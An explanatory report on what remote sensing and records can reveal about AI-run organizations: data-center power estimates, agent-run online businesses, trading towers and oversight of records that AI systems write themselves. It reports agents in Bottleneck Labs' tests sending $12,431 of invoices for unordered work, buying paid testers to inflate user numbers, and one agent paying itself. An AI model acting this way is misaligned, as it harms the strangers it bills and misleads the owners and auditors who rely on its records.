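# What satellites and other remote sensors can see of AI-run organizations

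## What an AI-run organization does in the physical world, and what sensors record

An AI-run organization is a firm or agency in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, such as what to sell, whom to pay, which supplier to use and when to expand, regardless of who legally owns it. Remote sensing is measurement from a distance, by satellite, aircraft or drone. Analysts have long used it to monitor crops, mines and nuclear sites, and they now use it to monitor the data centers that run AI systems. An outsider can observe more of an AI-run organization this way if more of its activity takes place in buildings, machines and vehicles rather than in software alone.

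Legal scholars have begun to describe such organizations. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form called the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation. People create and ultimately own an A-corp, but AI systems run it without continuous human oversight. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a way to use existing US company law to create a company with no human members. A person forms a limited liability company, signs an operating agreement that binds it to do whatever an autonomous program specifies, and then withdraws. The paper acknowledges that an entity without human managers is near the limit of what the law allows. AI systems already manage some small businesses, including the online ventures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which AI models compete to make a profit in the real world.

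### Why measure from outside

Auditors, tax inspectors and regulators work mostly from an organization's own records. In an AI-run organization, the systems that make the decisions may also write the invoices, logs and reports about them, so the records can all agree with one another and still contain the same mistake or deception. A sensor can measure the heat leaving a building without relying on those systems. The measurement may well be less precise than the records, but its errors have different causes, so a disagreement between the two is informative.

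One such disagreement concerns the Hail Creek coal mine in Australia. *Coal mine methane emissions much higher than previously reported* (Lyne, 2025) describes how researchers flew two methane instruments over the mine in September 2023. If the mine kept up the rate they measured for a whole year, it would emit three to eight times what its operator, Glencore, had reported. The gap could arise without anyone lying, because Glencore had applied a state-wide formula based on coal output and had not measured the gas. An earlier satellite estimate was even higher, at more than 12 times the reported emissions, according to *Glencore mine spews more methane than it reports, study finds*, possibly because the satellite's coarser pixels mixed in gas from neighboring pits. Glencore rejected the aircraft results, according to Mining Magazine's *Study finds Glencore significantly underreported Hail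 Creek emissions*. Both measurements put emissions above the reported figure but differ widely on how far above, which is common in remote sensing.

### From electricity to heat

Every decision an AI model makes is computed on chips that draw electricity. The chips store almost none of that energy and move nothing outside the building, so nearly all of it turns into heat. Servers that draw ten megawatts of electricity give off about ten megawatts of heat, as much as 5,000 two-kilowatt room heaters.

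The heat has to leave the building or the chips will overheat. Modern AI data centers need so much cooling equipment that some of it sits on the roof or the ground outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group catalogs AI data centers, distinguishes them from warehouses and factories by their combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Each of these is a footprint, a physical mark of an activity that an outsider can observe without the organization's cooperation.

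Other footprints come before the first chip draws power, when a contractor clears land, lays foundations and puts up steel, a utility builds the grid connection, and trucks deliver the hardware. The spending is so large that it is hard to hide. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at about $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works.

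People still run most large data centers, but AI-run organizations depend on the same machines, so methods for measuring data centers also apply to them. These methods can identify computing, but linking it to a particular organization is much harder. An AI-run trading firm might be one of hundreds of tenants renting computing in someone else's data center, with all their heat leaving through the same fans. An organization whose AI systems also direct robots, factories or ships leaves more physical traces because it moves things.

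### Capacity, use and the units of computing

IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment alone draws, in megawatts (MW). The whole facility draws more, since pumps, fans, power supplies and lights need electricity too. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the facility's total power divided by its IT power. At a PUE of 1.2, each megawatt of computing needs another 0.2 MW for the rest of the facility. Operators usually quote PUE as an annual average based on energy use, and Google's average for 2025 was 1.09. Epoch AI estimates the most power a site might need using a peak PUE, which compares power capacities and is a little higher because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's default values are 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

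Computing capacity can be measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, which Epoch AI sets at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. The unit is used to compare chips of different generations by their theoretical peak speed.

A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents could use 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or fewer of its newer B200s, each of which does the work of about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI estimates IT power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip, and then by 1.14 for the remaining IT equipment. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.275 kW per chip. B200s in the large racks that Nvidia sells as the GB200 NVL72 take about 1.2 kW each before overheads, which Epoch AI covers with a single factor of 1.74.

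| | H100 servers | B200 chips in GB200 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | about 3,960 |
| IT power per chip, overheads included | 1.45 kW | 2.09 kW |
| IT power at capacity | 14.5 MW | 8.3 MW |
| Facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4 | 20.3 MW | 11.6 MW |

The two sites could do the same amount of computing, but one needs 1.75 times as much power as the other. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but didn't know which chips were inside would still be uncertain about the amount of computing by that factor. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a round figure of 10 MW of heat for 10,000 H100-equivalents, which falls between the two columns and is a good enough rule of thumb.

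All the figures in the table describe capacity, the most that a site could run, rather than use, which is what it is running now. Suppose that the computing equipment at the H100 site averages 60% of its maximum draw over a year, with an average PUE of 1.3. The facility then draws an average of 14.5 × 0.6 × 1.3, or about 11 MW. Someone who sized the site from its cooling equipment would correctly estimate its capacity at near 20 MW, while someone with access to the electricity meter would correctly read its average use as 11 MW.

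### The sensors

Most sensors are described by their resolution, which is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and their revisit time, which is the interval between chances to image the same place. The last column of the table shows how many pixels fall on a data hall of 100 by 200 meters at each sensor's resolution.

| Sensor | Resolution | Revisit time | Pixels on the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
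| Free optical (Sentinel-2) | 10 m | 5 days at the equator, 2–3 at mid-latitudes | 200 |
| Commercial optical | 30–50 cm | up to several times a day, to order | 80,000–220,000 |
| Commercial thermal (HotSat-2) | 3.5 m | daily, as advertised | 1,600 |
| Free thermal (Landsat) | about 100 m | 8 days with two satellites | 2 |
| Free radar (Sentinel-1) | about 5 by 20 m | 6–12 days | 200 |
| Night lights (Black Marble) | about 500 m | daily | less than a tenth of one |
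| Aircraft and drones | centimeters | on demand, with airspace access | millions |

Optical imagery is made from reflected sunlight. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites supply it for free, and ESA (2015) gives their best resolution as 10 m, which is enough to tell when a site was cleared and when a roof was added. ESA's *SENTINEL-2 MISSION GUIDE* notes that the satellites' revisit times assume clear skies. Over a cloudy region, the gap between usable pictures can be far longer.

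Identifying equipment takes commercial images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives 50 cm as the minimum resolution for recognizing substations, generators and cooling towers, while the small fans on air-cooled chillers are visible only at about 30 cm or finer. Images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars. European Space Imaging's *Vantor WorldView Legion Satellites* (2024) advertises up to 15 revisits a day in some locations with six satellites. That figure is a reseller's best case, and few outside observers could pay for images that often.

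Thermal imagery records infrared radiation and shows how warm surfaces are. Until recently, civilians mostly had to choose between coarse satellite data, such as Landsat's, and hiring an aircraft. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu operates, went into orbit on March 30, 2026, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *HOTSAT-2*. It crosses the equator at noon and, on the other side of the Earth, around midnight, when no sunlight is warming the roofs. UP42's *SatVu*, a sales page, advertises daily images from anywhere in the world and uses a data center in Abilene, Texas, as an example. The catalog starts only in 2026, so new images can't be compared with a long record.

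Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echo. BELSPO's *Sentinel-2C*, a page from Belgium's federal science office, describes the European radar mission Sentinel-1 as working in all weather, day and night. Radar detects new structures under cloud that would block an optical satellite's view for weeks, but it does not measure temperature.

Night-light data cover far more ground in far less detail. One pixel of NASA's *Black Marble/Nighttime Lights* is wider than most data center buildings, and servers give off no visible light, so the data suit towns and countries better than single sites. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, the economist Martinez (2022) compared older night-light images with official statistics and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez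 said that these governments avoid inflating figures that third parties can check, such as trade, and instead inflate public investment and government consumption. If AI-run organizations responded to scrutiny the same way, their reports would be most reliable on the matters that outsiders can measure.

Aircraft and drones can capture centimeter-scale detail and photograph a building from the side. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to check whether a data center has started operating and what kind of cooling it uses. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a state can close its airspace to aircraft and drones, whereas a satellite needs no permission.

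### Records that are not images

Investigators rarely rely on images alone. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application often lists their number and power, sometimes with the building plans attached. Backup capacity is a rough guide to the site's peak demand, though Epoch AI warns that at the largest AI sites it increasingly falls well short of that demand. Although the permit is backed by legal penalties, it describes a plan using details the company supplied, not measurements of the site.

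Utility data are closer to a measurement, because another company owns the meter. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a computing site typically draws a high load that varies little between day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have flat loads, so this pattern can narrow the list of candidates but can't identify a computing site by itself. Outsiders also need the utility's help to get the data. Goods at sea can be tracked through ship transponders. International rules require larger vessels to broadcast their identity, position and course by radio, and anyone with a receiver can log the signal. The crew can switch the transponder off or enter false data, so analysts check the broadcasts against radar or optical images.

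### Four questions for every case

An outsider assessing any suspected or declared operation wants to know whether a site exists, how large it is, whether it is running, and whose work it is doing. The evidence for each question is weaker than for the one before it.

Confirming that a site exists is easy once its rough location is known. Epoch AI learned from a newspaper that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, searched the county for cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Searching without a tip is much harder, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to trying to detect secret data centers. Every method has a detection floor, a size below which it cannot distinguish a computing site from an ordinary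 building. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later.

Remote sensing has made the most progress in estimating size. Epoch AI estimates IT power from the number and type of cooling units, and thinks that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The Federation of American Scientists cites a late 2024 argument by Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that chip numbers, chip types and power consumption are all difficult to extract from satellite images. Heim and Pilz are clearly right about chip types, and the 1.75-fold gap in the example above comes from not knowing the type. But power capacity has turned out to be easier to estimate than they expected.

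Optical images are poor evidence of whether a site is running. A finished data center looks much the same from one month to the next, and cars in the parking lot show only that staff are probably there. Thermal images may be more useful, and the Federation of American Scientists proposes further research on working data centers, where heat from roofs, chillers and substations could be visible. A meter reading would be better still. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite or aerial images, including infrared, with inspections of suspect sites. Even a good heat measurement gives only the power that the machines are drawing, and no sensor can show whether a server is using that power to train a model, answer customers or repeat a failed job.

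An image of a site shows almost nothing about whose work is done there. AI companies rent computing from cloud companies under contracts that are often secret, and Epoch AI says that even after a perfect analysis of a building, it sometimes cannot tell who uses it or how much of it they use. Leases, company filings and leaks can sometimes identify the tenant, but not whether people or AI systems make the tenant's decisions. Heat measurements can't settle that either, because the same chips give off the same heat in both cases.

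## Online businesses, a shop and a café run by AI agents

The organizations that come closest to being AI-run today are very small, and most exist only online. Each depends on an AI agent, a language model that repeatedly reads the result of its last step, chooses the next one and carries it out with tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment system. Several companies have given agents real money to run businesses and have published the results, including the failures. These businesses are therefore easy to study, but almost none of them would be visible to remote sensors.

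### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs released the results of Make Me a Million-Bench on December 5, 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three models each started five businesses on November 30, with $1,000 for each, and ran them for 77 hours. Every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a Stripe payment account, web hosting, a browser and email, and the models could start further agents. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Each business also had to sell something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

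| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Revenue | $697.91 | $0 | $128 |
| Average loss per business | $203 | $89 | $256 |
| Smallest and largest loss | $95 and $503 | $18 and $254 | $130 and $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total. That excludes computing costs, which Faisal notes Andon Labs did not publish. Astra came first by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising and sold nothing. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, adds that Andon Labs attributed this strategy more to pessimism than to data. Claude's revenue came mostly from energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programs, but it spent more on advertising than it earned. All 12 customers came through Google Ads.

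The rules also pushed the businesses toward products with no physical footprint. A seller with no premises that must deliver within a day will tend to sell documents, because it can email them. A few of those documents, such as funeral programs, were presumably printed.

### Bottleneck Labs' agents

Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, gave them more equipment and fewer rules. Its *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour run in July 2026. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a Mac mini computer, an email account, $350 and control of GutCheck, an iPhone app already on sale. *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) describes the app as a toilet diary for people with irritable bowel syndrome, and explains that the testers' software kept the model working around the clock by regularly sending it a message to continue.

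The agent made some sensible changes to the app's code but could not advertise it. Websites' bot checks blocked it from posting, and its attempts to set up paid advertising failed. It then spent $99.50 on a campaign with 50 paid testers to raise the user count, and emailed existing testers in bulk. By the end, the app had grown from 61 users to 66 and had no new revenue. At one point Chrome used up the Mac mini's memory and stopped the work for three hours, one of the few events in the run that had a definite physical location.

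The second test, in August, was larger. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had a Mac mini, $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they sent 2,797 emails, and two of them sent invoices totaling $12,431 to strangers who had ordered nothing. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. The only revenue was $5 that one agent had paid itself. Almost all the agents spent most of their time waiting, and one paused for more than 40 hours straight.

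### Steve-001

Both companies set up their tests to publish the results, whereas Skyfall AI is trying to make money. In a July 2026 press release, it announced that it had 25 researchers and wanted to buy a small software business and make it fully autonomous. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that by November the company's system of agents, Steve-001, was running three small digital businesses that the company had acquired. By Skyfall's figures, monthly revenue has risen by 127.7% at one business and is 3% below its level at purchase at another. The third is too new to judge.

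Steve-001 is a borderline case because a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. It counts as an AI-run organization if the agents make most of the day-to-day decisions, and they appear to. Stanciuc describes two agents that kept handing the same website update back and forth until the system changed its own rules so that a third agent would settle such disputes.

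The acquisitions matter for remote sensing because people ran these businesses before the agents did. The websites can stay on the same servers and serve the same customers while software takes over the decisions. Skyfall was looking for companies with few or no employees and, according to press reports, planned to offer any workers a departure package. The largest physical change might be that a few people stop traveling to an office.

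### What the online businesses touched

| Business | Physical things involved | Visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| Make Me a Million-Bench (15 businesses) | Servers for the models, websites, email and payments; customers' phones and computers; paper, if customers printed their documents | Nothing specific to the business |
| GutCheck, July | One Mac mini; servers; the phones of users and paid testers | Nothing specific to the business |
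| Seven agents, August | Seven Mac minis; servers; the devices of people who received the emails and invoices | Nothing specific to the business |
| Steve-001 (three businesses) | Servers; customers' devices; any workplace the former staff used | Nothing specific to the business |

All the businesses also relied on ordinary internet cables and routers. The Mac minis are the only machines in the table that an agent had to itself, and they were indoors and small enough to fit on a shelf. The servers are in data centers, but each business used only a tiny part of them.

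### From tokens to kilowatts

The July run shows how tiny that part is. The agent used 320.7 million prompt tokens in 24 hours. A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average, and prompt tokens are those a model reads rather than writes. The number is so high because the model rereads the history of its work at every step. The run made 1,129 tool calls, so the average was about 284,000 tokens per call. AI companies cache, or store, the results of processing a text so that rereading it takes much less energy.

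The companies that make the leading models do not publish their energy use per token, so outsiders have to infer it. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, started from an Epoch AI estimate that a ChatGPT query takes 40 watt-hours (Wh) if it has a prompt of 100,000 tokens and an answer of about 530. Anthropic charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token. Couch assumed that the energy follows the same ratio and solved for the input:

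40 Wh ÷ (0.1 + 5 × 0.00053) million tokens ≈ 390 Wh per million input tokens

Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens, so Couch estimated that they use 39 Wh per million. Prices reflect business strategy as well as energy, and Couch calls the estimate napkin math. As a rough check, scaling the figures up to Anthropic's revenue at the time, about $10 billion a year, implies that the company used 85 MW to answer requests. This is consistent with an Epoch AI researcher's separate estimate of more than 80 MW. Because the Epoch AI figure is only a lower bound, the real energy per token could be higher.

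A later estimate, in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, uses more data. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather went through eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He had used 3.2 billion tokens, 96% of them cached text that the model was rereading. He applied three published methods, including Couch's, and estimated that this took about 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of data center electricity, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. Much of the range comes from the cached tokens, which he assumed take between 1% and 25% of the energy of new ones. The total works out to 53 Wh per million tokens, with a range of 22 to 103.

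The July agent worked much like Claude Code, so a similar share of cached tokens is a reasonable assumption. The last row of the table instead shows the figures with every token counted as new.

| Energy per million tokens | Energy in 24 hours | Average power | Such agents in 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Wh (The Climate Brink, low) | 7 kWh | 0.3 kW | 34,000 |
| 53 Wh (The Climate Brink, central) | 17 kWh | 0.7 kW | 14,000 |
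| 103 Wh (The Climate Brink, high) | 33 kWh | 1.4 kW | 7,300 |
| 390 Wh (Couch, nothing cached) | 125 kWh | 5.2 kW | 1,900 |

The central figure may be too low or too high. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, fitted an energy model to measurements of 13 language models on Nvidia's H100 chips. They found that without caching, an agent's request takes 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one, and with caching, 4.8 times as much. Caching saves less energy than its price suggests, because the chip has to fetch the stored results from memory again for every token it writes. If the same proportion held for the July agent, the 5.2 kW in the last row would fall only to 1.9 kW. But *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the company Watershed, warns that laboratory benchmarks overstate energy use by 4 to 20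 times, because they miss savings that companies make at scale, such as processing many customers' requests together.

Spending provides another check on energy use, one that doesn't depend on the share of cached tokens. Bottleneck Labs puts the July agent's total loss at $447, but its balance fell by only $99.50. The remaining $347.50 was probably the bill for the model. Couch's use came to about 75 Wh per dollar, and at that rate the agent would have used 26 kWh, or 1.1 kW on average. For the seven agents in August, Bottleneck Labs reports about $2,800 of spending on models, which gives about 210 kWh over 72 hours, or 0.4 kW per agent. The lower figure is consistent with how much time those agents spent waiting. Both results are rough because prices differ between models, but they fall within the range in the table.

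An average of 0.7 kW is about a third of the power of a small room heater. A 10 MW site, which is close to the smallest that current methods can detect, draws 14,000 times as much. Even without caching, the July agent would use only about 0.05% of that site's power. If all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' test had each averaged 0.7 kW, they would have drawn about 11 kW in total.

### The tenant problem

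An organization with 14,000 busy agents would use the full power capacity of a 10 MW site, but it would not need its own site. The computing happens in a shared data center, so the footprint is the landlord's and nothing about it identifies the tenant. Because of this tenant problem, an outsider who found the right building still could not connect it to the organization.

More than one company often stands between an AI-run business and the building that houses its computing. Bottleneck Labs paid to use an OpenAI model. OpenAI rents much of its computing from cloud companies such as Oracle, and a cloud company may lease the building from a developer. Epoch AI notes that deals between AI companies and cloud companies are often secret, but that secrecy hides only the connection between those two companies. Knowing that OpenAI used a certain building in July would not reveal that one of its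 many customers was an agent trying to sell a toilet diary.

The agent may also have run in more than one building. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* explains that several data centers can serve the same model, depending on where the user is, how fast the connection is and which site has spare capacity. Within each site, a chip can process requests from many customers at once. The agent's 0.7 kW was therefore probably the sum of small shares of the power used by many chips, possibly in different states. The August test used models from several companies, including OpenAI and Alibaba, so it probably added a little heat to data centers with several unrelated owners.

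The errors in measuring a large site's power capacity are also far bigger than the power most tenants use. Epoch AI has unusually many sources on the capacity of the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas. The six sources range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the 51 MW difference could power about 70,000 agents like the one in July.

The problem is smaller when one tenant fills a whole building, because the building's power use and heat then follow that tenant's activity, and one lease or leaked contract is enough to identify the tenant. So far this applies to the companies that develop AI models, not to the businesses that agents run.

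### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and a café in Stockholm. In each, an AI manager took charge of leased premises, ordered stock and hired people to do the physical work. Andon Labs had started with a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubts people could run the machine much better than the agent now does, and that agents are hiring staff, managing supply chains and passing government labor inspections. Petersson has an interest in saying so, and the café did less well. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before Andon Labs replaced it with OpenAI's GPT.

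Unlike the online businesses, a shop or café occupies a building that a satellite can photograph. In a commercial image with 30 cm pixels, a delivery van 6 meters long and 2 meters wide covers about 20 by 7 pixels, and a person covers one or two. With enough images, an analyst could date the opening, count some of the deliveries and perhaps notice a line outside the door. But shops and cafés usually move into existing buildings, so the opening may not change the roof. Most of what matters to the business, such as stock, prices and staff at work, is indoors.

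None of these observations would show that an AI system was in charge, because the vans and customers would look the same if a person ran the place. When one AI system replaced another as manager in Stockholm, the premises, the deliveries and the heat from the kitchen didn't have to change. The manager's computing presumably moved from one company's data centers to another's, but if the café's agent uses about as much computing as Bottleneck's did in July, that computing draws less power than a commercial coffee machine.

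The visible activity at the shop and the café is the work of the people there, and if robots replaced them, the robots' work would be visible too.

### What leases, payrolls and payments would show

Paper records reveal more about these businesses than images do. A lease gives an address, a start date and the name of a legally responsible tenant. A payroll shows how many people work there, for how many hours and in what jobs. A café that pays several baristas and no manager would be worth investigating, although many owners manage their own cafés and don't appear on the payroll.

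Even a business with no premises has bank records. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* describes a service that lets an agent open and run a business account. Bottleneck's agents used Meow accounts. The account still legally belongs to a person or a registered company, according to *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*, from the investment firm Archetype. An investigator authorized to see the bank's files could therefore find someone to hold responsible, but the files would not show whether that person makes any decisions.

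The pattern of payments is better evidence on that question. In the August test, the seven agents' models cost about $2,800 to run, nearly eight times the $360 they spent on everything else. A company with no payroll that pays most of its money to AI companies is probably leaving much of its work to AI systems. This pattern would be less clear for the shop and the café, where wages, rent and stock may well cost more than the model. Payments also wouldn't reveal an organization that ran a free model on its own computers.

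Some of these records can mislead. In August, one agent sent 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work nobody had ordered, and an auditor who relied on invoices would have taken it for a busy company. The July agent's paid testers would have made GutCheck look more popular than it was, and the agent that paid itself $5 created a real payment that didn't come from a customer. Bank statements are harder to fake than invoices because the bank keeps its own copy, but even a correct statement doesn't show why someone paid.

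The most direct evidence of who makes a business's decisions is a log of the agent's instructions and actions. Bottleneck Labs publishes the full logs from its August test, but an ordinary business would have no reason to. It is simpler at Andon Market and the café, where a labor inspector can ask the staff who sets their hours and answers their questions.

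## Trading, software and persuasion: work with little or no trace of its own

The businesses that agents run today are too small for a satellite to detect, whatever they sell. Some kinds of work are hard to see even on a large scale. A trading firm can move billions of dollars, a research team can break an encryption scheme, and a propaganda campaign can reach several countries, all by sending data through cables shared with everyone else. AI systems are well suited to this work because it requires no physical labor. But some of it does leave visible traces, since the fastest kind of trading needs towers, antennas and land.

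### Trading and the speed of light

An order to buy a share is a short message that outside observers can't pick out of the traffic in a cable. But they can see the equipment that some firms have built to make the message arrive sooner.

The best-documented case is the link between Chicago's futures market and the stock exchanges of New Jersey. CME Group, which runs the futures market, has its data center in Aurora, Illinois, and Nasdaq has one in Carteret, New Jersey. A future on a stock index is worth almost the same as the stocks in the index, so when the price of one moves, the other usually follows. A firm that learns of a move in Chicago before its rivals do can trade in New Jersey at the old price. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014), a paper on markets and their regulation, gives the minimum time for the news to make the trip as 3.93 milliseconds (ms), the time light would take in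 a vacuum.

Glass in an optical fiber has a refractive index of about 1.47, so light takes about 1.47 times as long to travel through it as to cross the same distance in a vacuum. Radio waves in air travel only about 0.03% slower than in a vacuum. The table applies these figures to straight lines between the end points.

| Route | Distance | Through air | Through fiber | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
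| Aurora to Carteret | 1,180 km | 3.93 ms | 5.78 ms | 1.85 ms |
| Chicago to London | 6,350 km | 21.2 ms | 31.1 ms | 9.9 ms |

Real cables bend around obstacles, so the actual saving is usually larger. Trading firms paid heavily for it. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, 2013) cites media reports that Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a fiber link along the route. The paper estimates that the better microwave networks could come within 0.1 ms of the limit for about $5 million more.

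A microwave link is easier to see than a buried cable because it needs a chain of towers, each within sight of the next. In the United States it also needs licenses from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Laughlin and his co-authors used these licenses to reconstruct 15 complete paths between Chicago and New Jersey, which together made up about a twentieth of all the microwave miles the FCC had licensed in two years. They then measured the delay between the two markets a second way, using the exchanges' price data to time how soon trades in New Jersey followed a price change in Chicago. The licenses show who built a tower and the price data show how fast the market reacted, but neither identifies the firm that sent a particular order.

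The towers and huts would be easy to overlook in a satellite image. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Gazillion-Dollar Standoff Over Two High-Frequency Trading Towers* describes a brick building near the CME data center, about the size of a one-car garage, with small dish antennas on poles beside it. A dish one meter across would span about three pixels in a 30 cm image, and because it points at the horizon, an image from overhead would mostly show its edge. The land records are more striking, since the trading firm Jump Trading paid $14 million in 2016 for the 31-acre plot around the hut, according to Magzter's *A Tale Of Two Towers*.

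### The antennas in West Chicago

Shortwave radio can cross an ocean, unlike microwave links between towers, because the upper atmosphere reflects it back to the ground. It carries far less data than microwave and fades in bad conditions. An outsider noticed that a few firms were trying it anyway.

Data Center Knowledge recounts how Bob Van Valzah, a radio amateur and engineer on leave from high-speed trading, strayed from his usual route and saw a tower beside railroad tracks, behind a bakery in West Chicago. It had four large antennas pointing toward Europe and a microwave dish pointing at the CME data center. In *Shortwave Trading*, his slides for a 2018 industry meeting, Van Valzah explains that it could not be a normal phone mast because it lacked the usual triangular head with antennas facing three ways. At the base he found a power meter whose bill apparently went to a phone company,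 and a pile of garbage with an interesting box in it.

FCC records showed that the Dutch trading firm IMC had a microwave antenna on the tower and that a company called Toggle Communications held an experimental license for other antennas there. One of Toggle's executives had the same name as an executive of IMC in the United States. IMC declined to comment, so the link between the companies rests on the shared tower and name, which are good evidence but not proof. More research led Van Valzah to Maple Park, Illinois. According to ARRL's *Experiments Look to Leverage Low-Latency HF to Shave Microseconds off Trade Times*, two towers there, about 170 feet high, held up a directional wire antenna. A microwave dish at the site also appeared to point toward the CME.

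Almost none of this evidence came from overhead sensors. Van Valzah identified the West Chicago site by the direction its antennas pointed, which is much easier to see from the road than from orbit, and then used public records to find a likely owner.

An AI-run trading firm might not need any such equipment. McKay Brothers, which has antennas near the CME data center, builds networks and leases access to traders, so the firm could use someone else's towers. Sensors could then see the towers but not which tenants were using them, as with a business that rents its computing. The firm could also choose not to compete on speed. A language model takes a good fraction of a second to write even a short answer, which is hundreds of times longer than the 1.85 ms at stake. In the fastest markets, simpler programs would have to place the orders, and the firm's AI systems could only write and adjust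 those programs. In slower markets, where a trade pays off over hours or weeks, an ordinary internet connection is enough.

### XTX Markets in Kajaani

Working out what to trade can take far more computing than placing the orders, and the data centers that do this work can be very visible. XTX Markets (2025), an algorithmic trading firm, announced in January 2025 that it would invest over €1 billion in a data center campus on 478 acres at Kajaani, Finland. The first building has 15,000 square meters of floor space and three data halls with 22.5 MW of IT power in total, and XTX intended to add four more buildings. According to a job advertisement, XTX Markets' *HPC Infrastructure Support Engineer*, the campus will house the firm's research cluster, with thousands of servers and hundreds of petabytes of storage. Researchers use the cluster to analyze market data and improve the trading algorithms.

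The cluster is too far from the exchanges to be used for trades that depend on speed. Kajaani is about 2,130 km from London, so a signal needs at least 10 ms to travel between them in fiber. That delay doesn't matter for research. XTX can develop its algorithms wherever land and power suit it, then copy them to machines close to the exchanges. Those machines are as hard to see as any other server.

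An outsider could estimate the size of the Kajaani site quite well. If all the floor space is on one level, the first building would cover about 150 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. With a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, it would need 27 to 31.5 MW at most. Filled with AI chips, it could hold about 15,500 H100-equivalents in older servers or 27,000 in B200 racks. Both figures are too high because part of the cluster consists of ordinary processors and storage, and a picture of the roof would not show how much.

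The state of the construction is less clear than the plan. Castrén's *YIT Data centre construction agreements with XTX Markets* (2025), a notice from the builder's law firm, dates the first contract, worth about €100 million, to December 2024 and the second building's contract to August 2025. *XTX Markets Data Center in Kajaani*, from the builder, YIT, gives the first half of 2026 as the completion date for the first building. But Data Center Map's directory page, *XTX Markets Kajaani Campus*, still listed the campus as under construction in July 2026. The directory may be out of date, and a builder can hand over a finished shell months before the servers arrive.

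In Digitalisation World's *XTX Markets partners with YIT for second data center in Finland*, XTX's chief operating officer, Mike Irwin, said the longer-term plans for later buildings were under review because of proposed changes to Finland's electricity tax. XTX seems to have kept building, since by June 2026 BeBeez had reposted a trade-press story about a contract with YIT for a third data center. New satellite images could settle how many buildings are up, but they could not show any trades. Even the cluster's power use would not reveal whether the firm was making money, because the cluster could run at full power on a losing strategy or stand half idle in the firm's most profitable week.

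### Sixty hours of cryptography

Software work doesn't have even a tower for remote sensors to detect. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that several agents running its Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. One agent dismissed the key idea as unworkable, and another made it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

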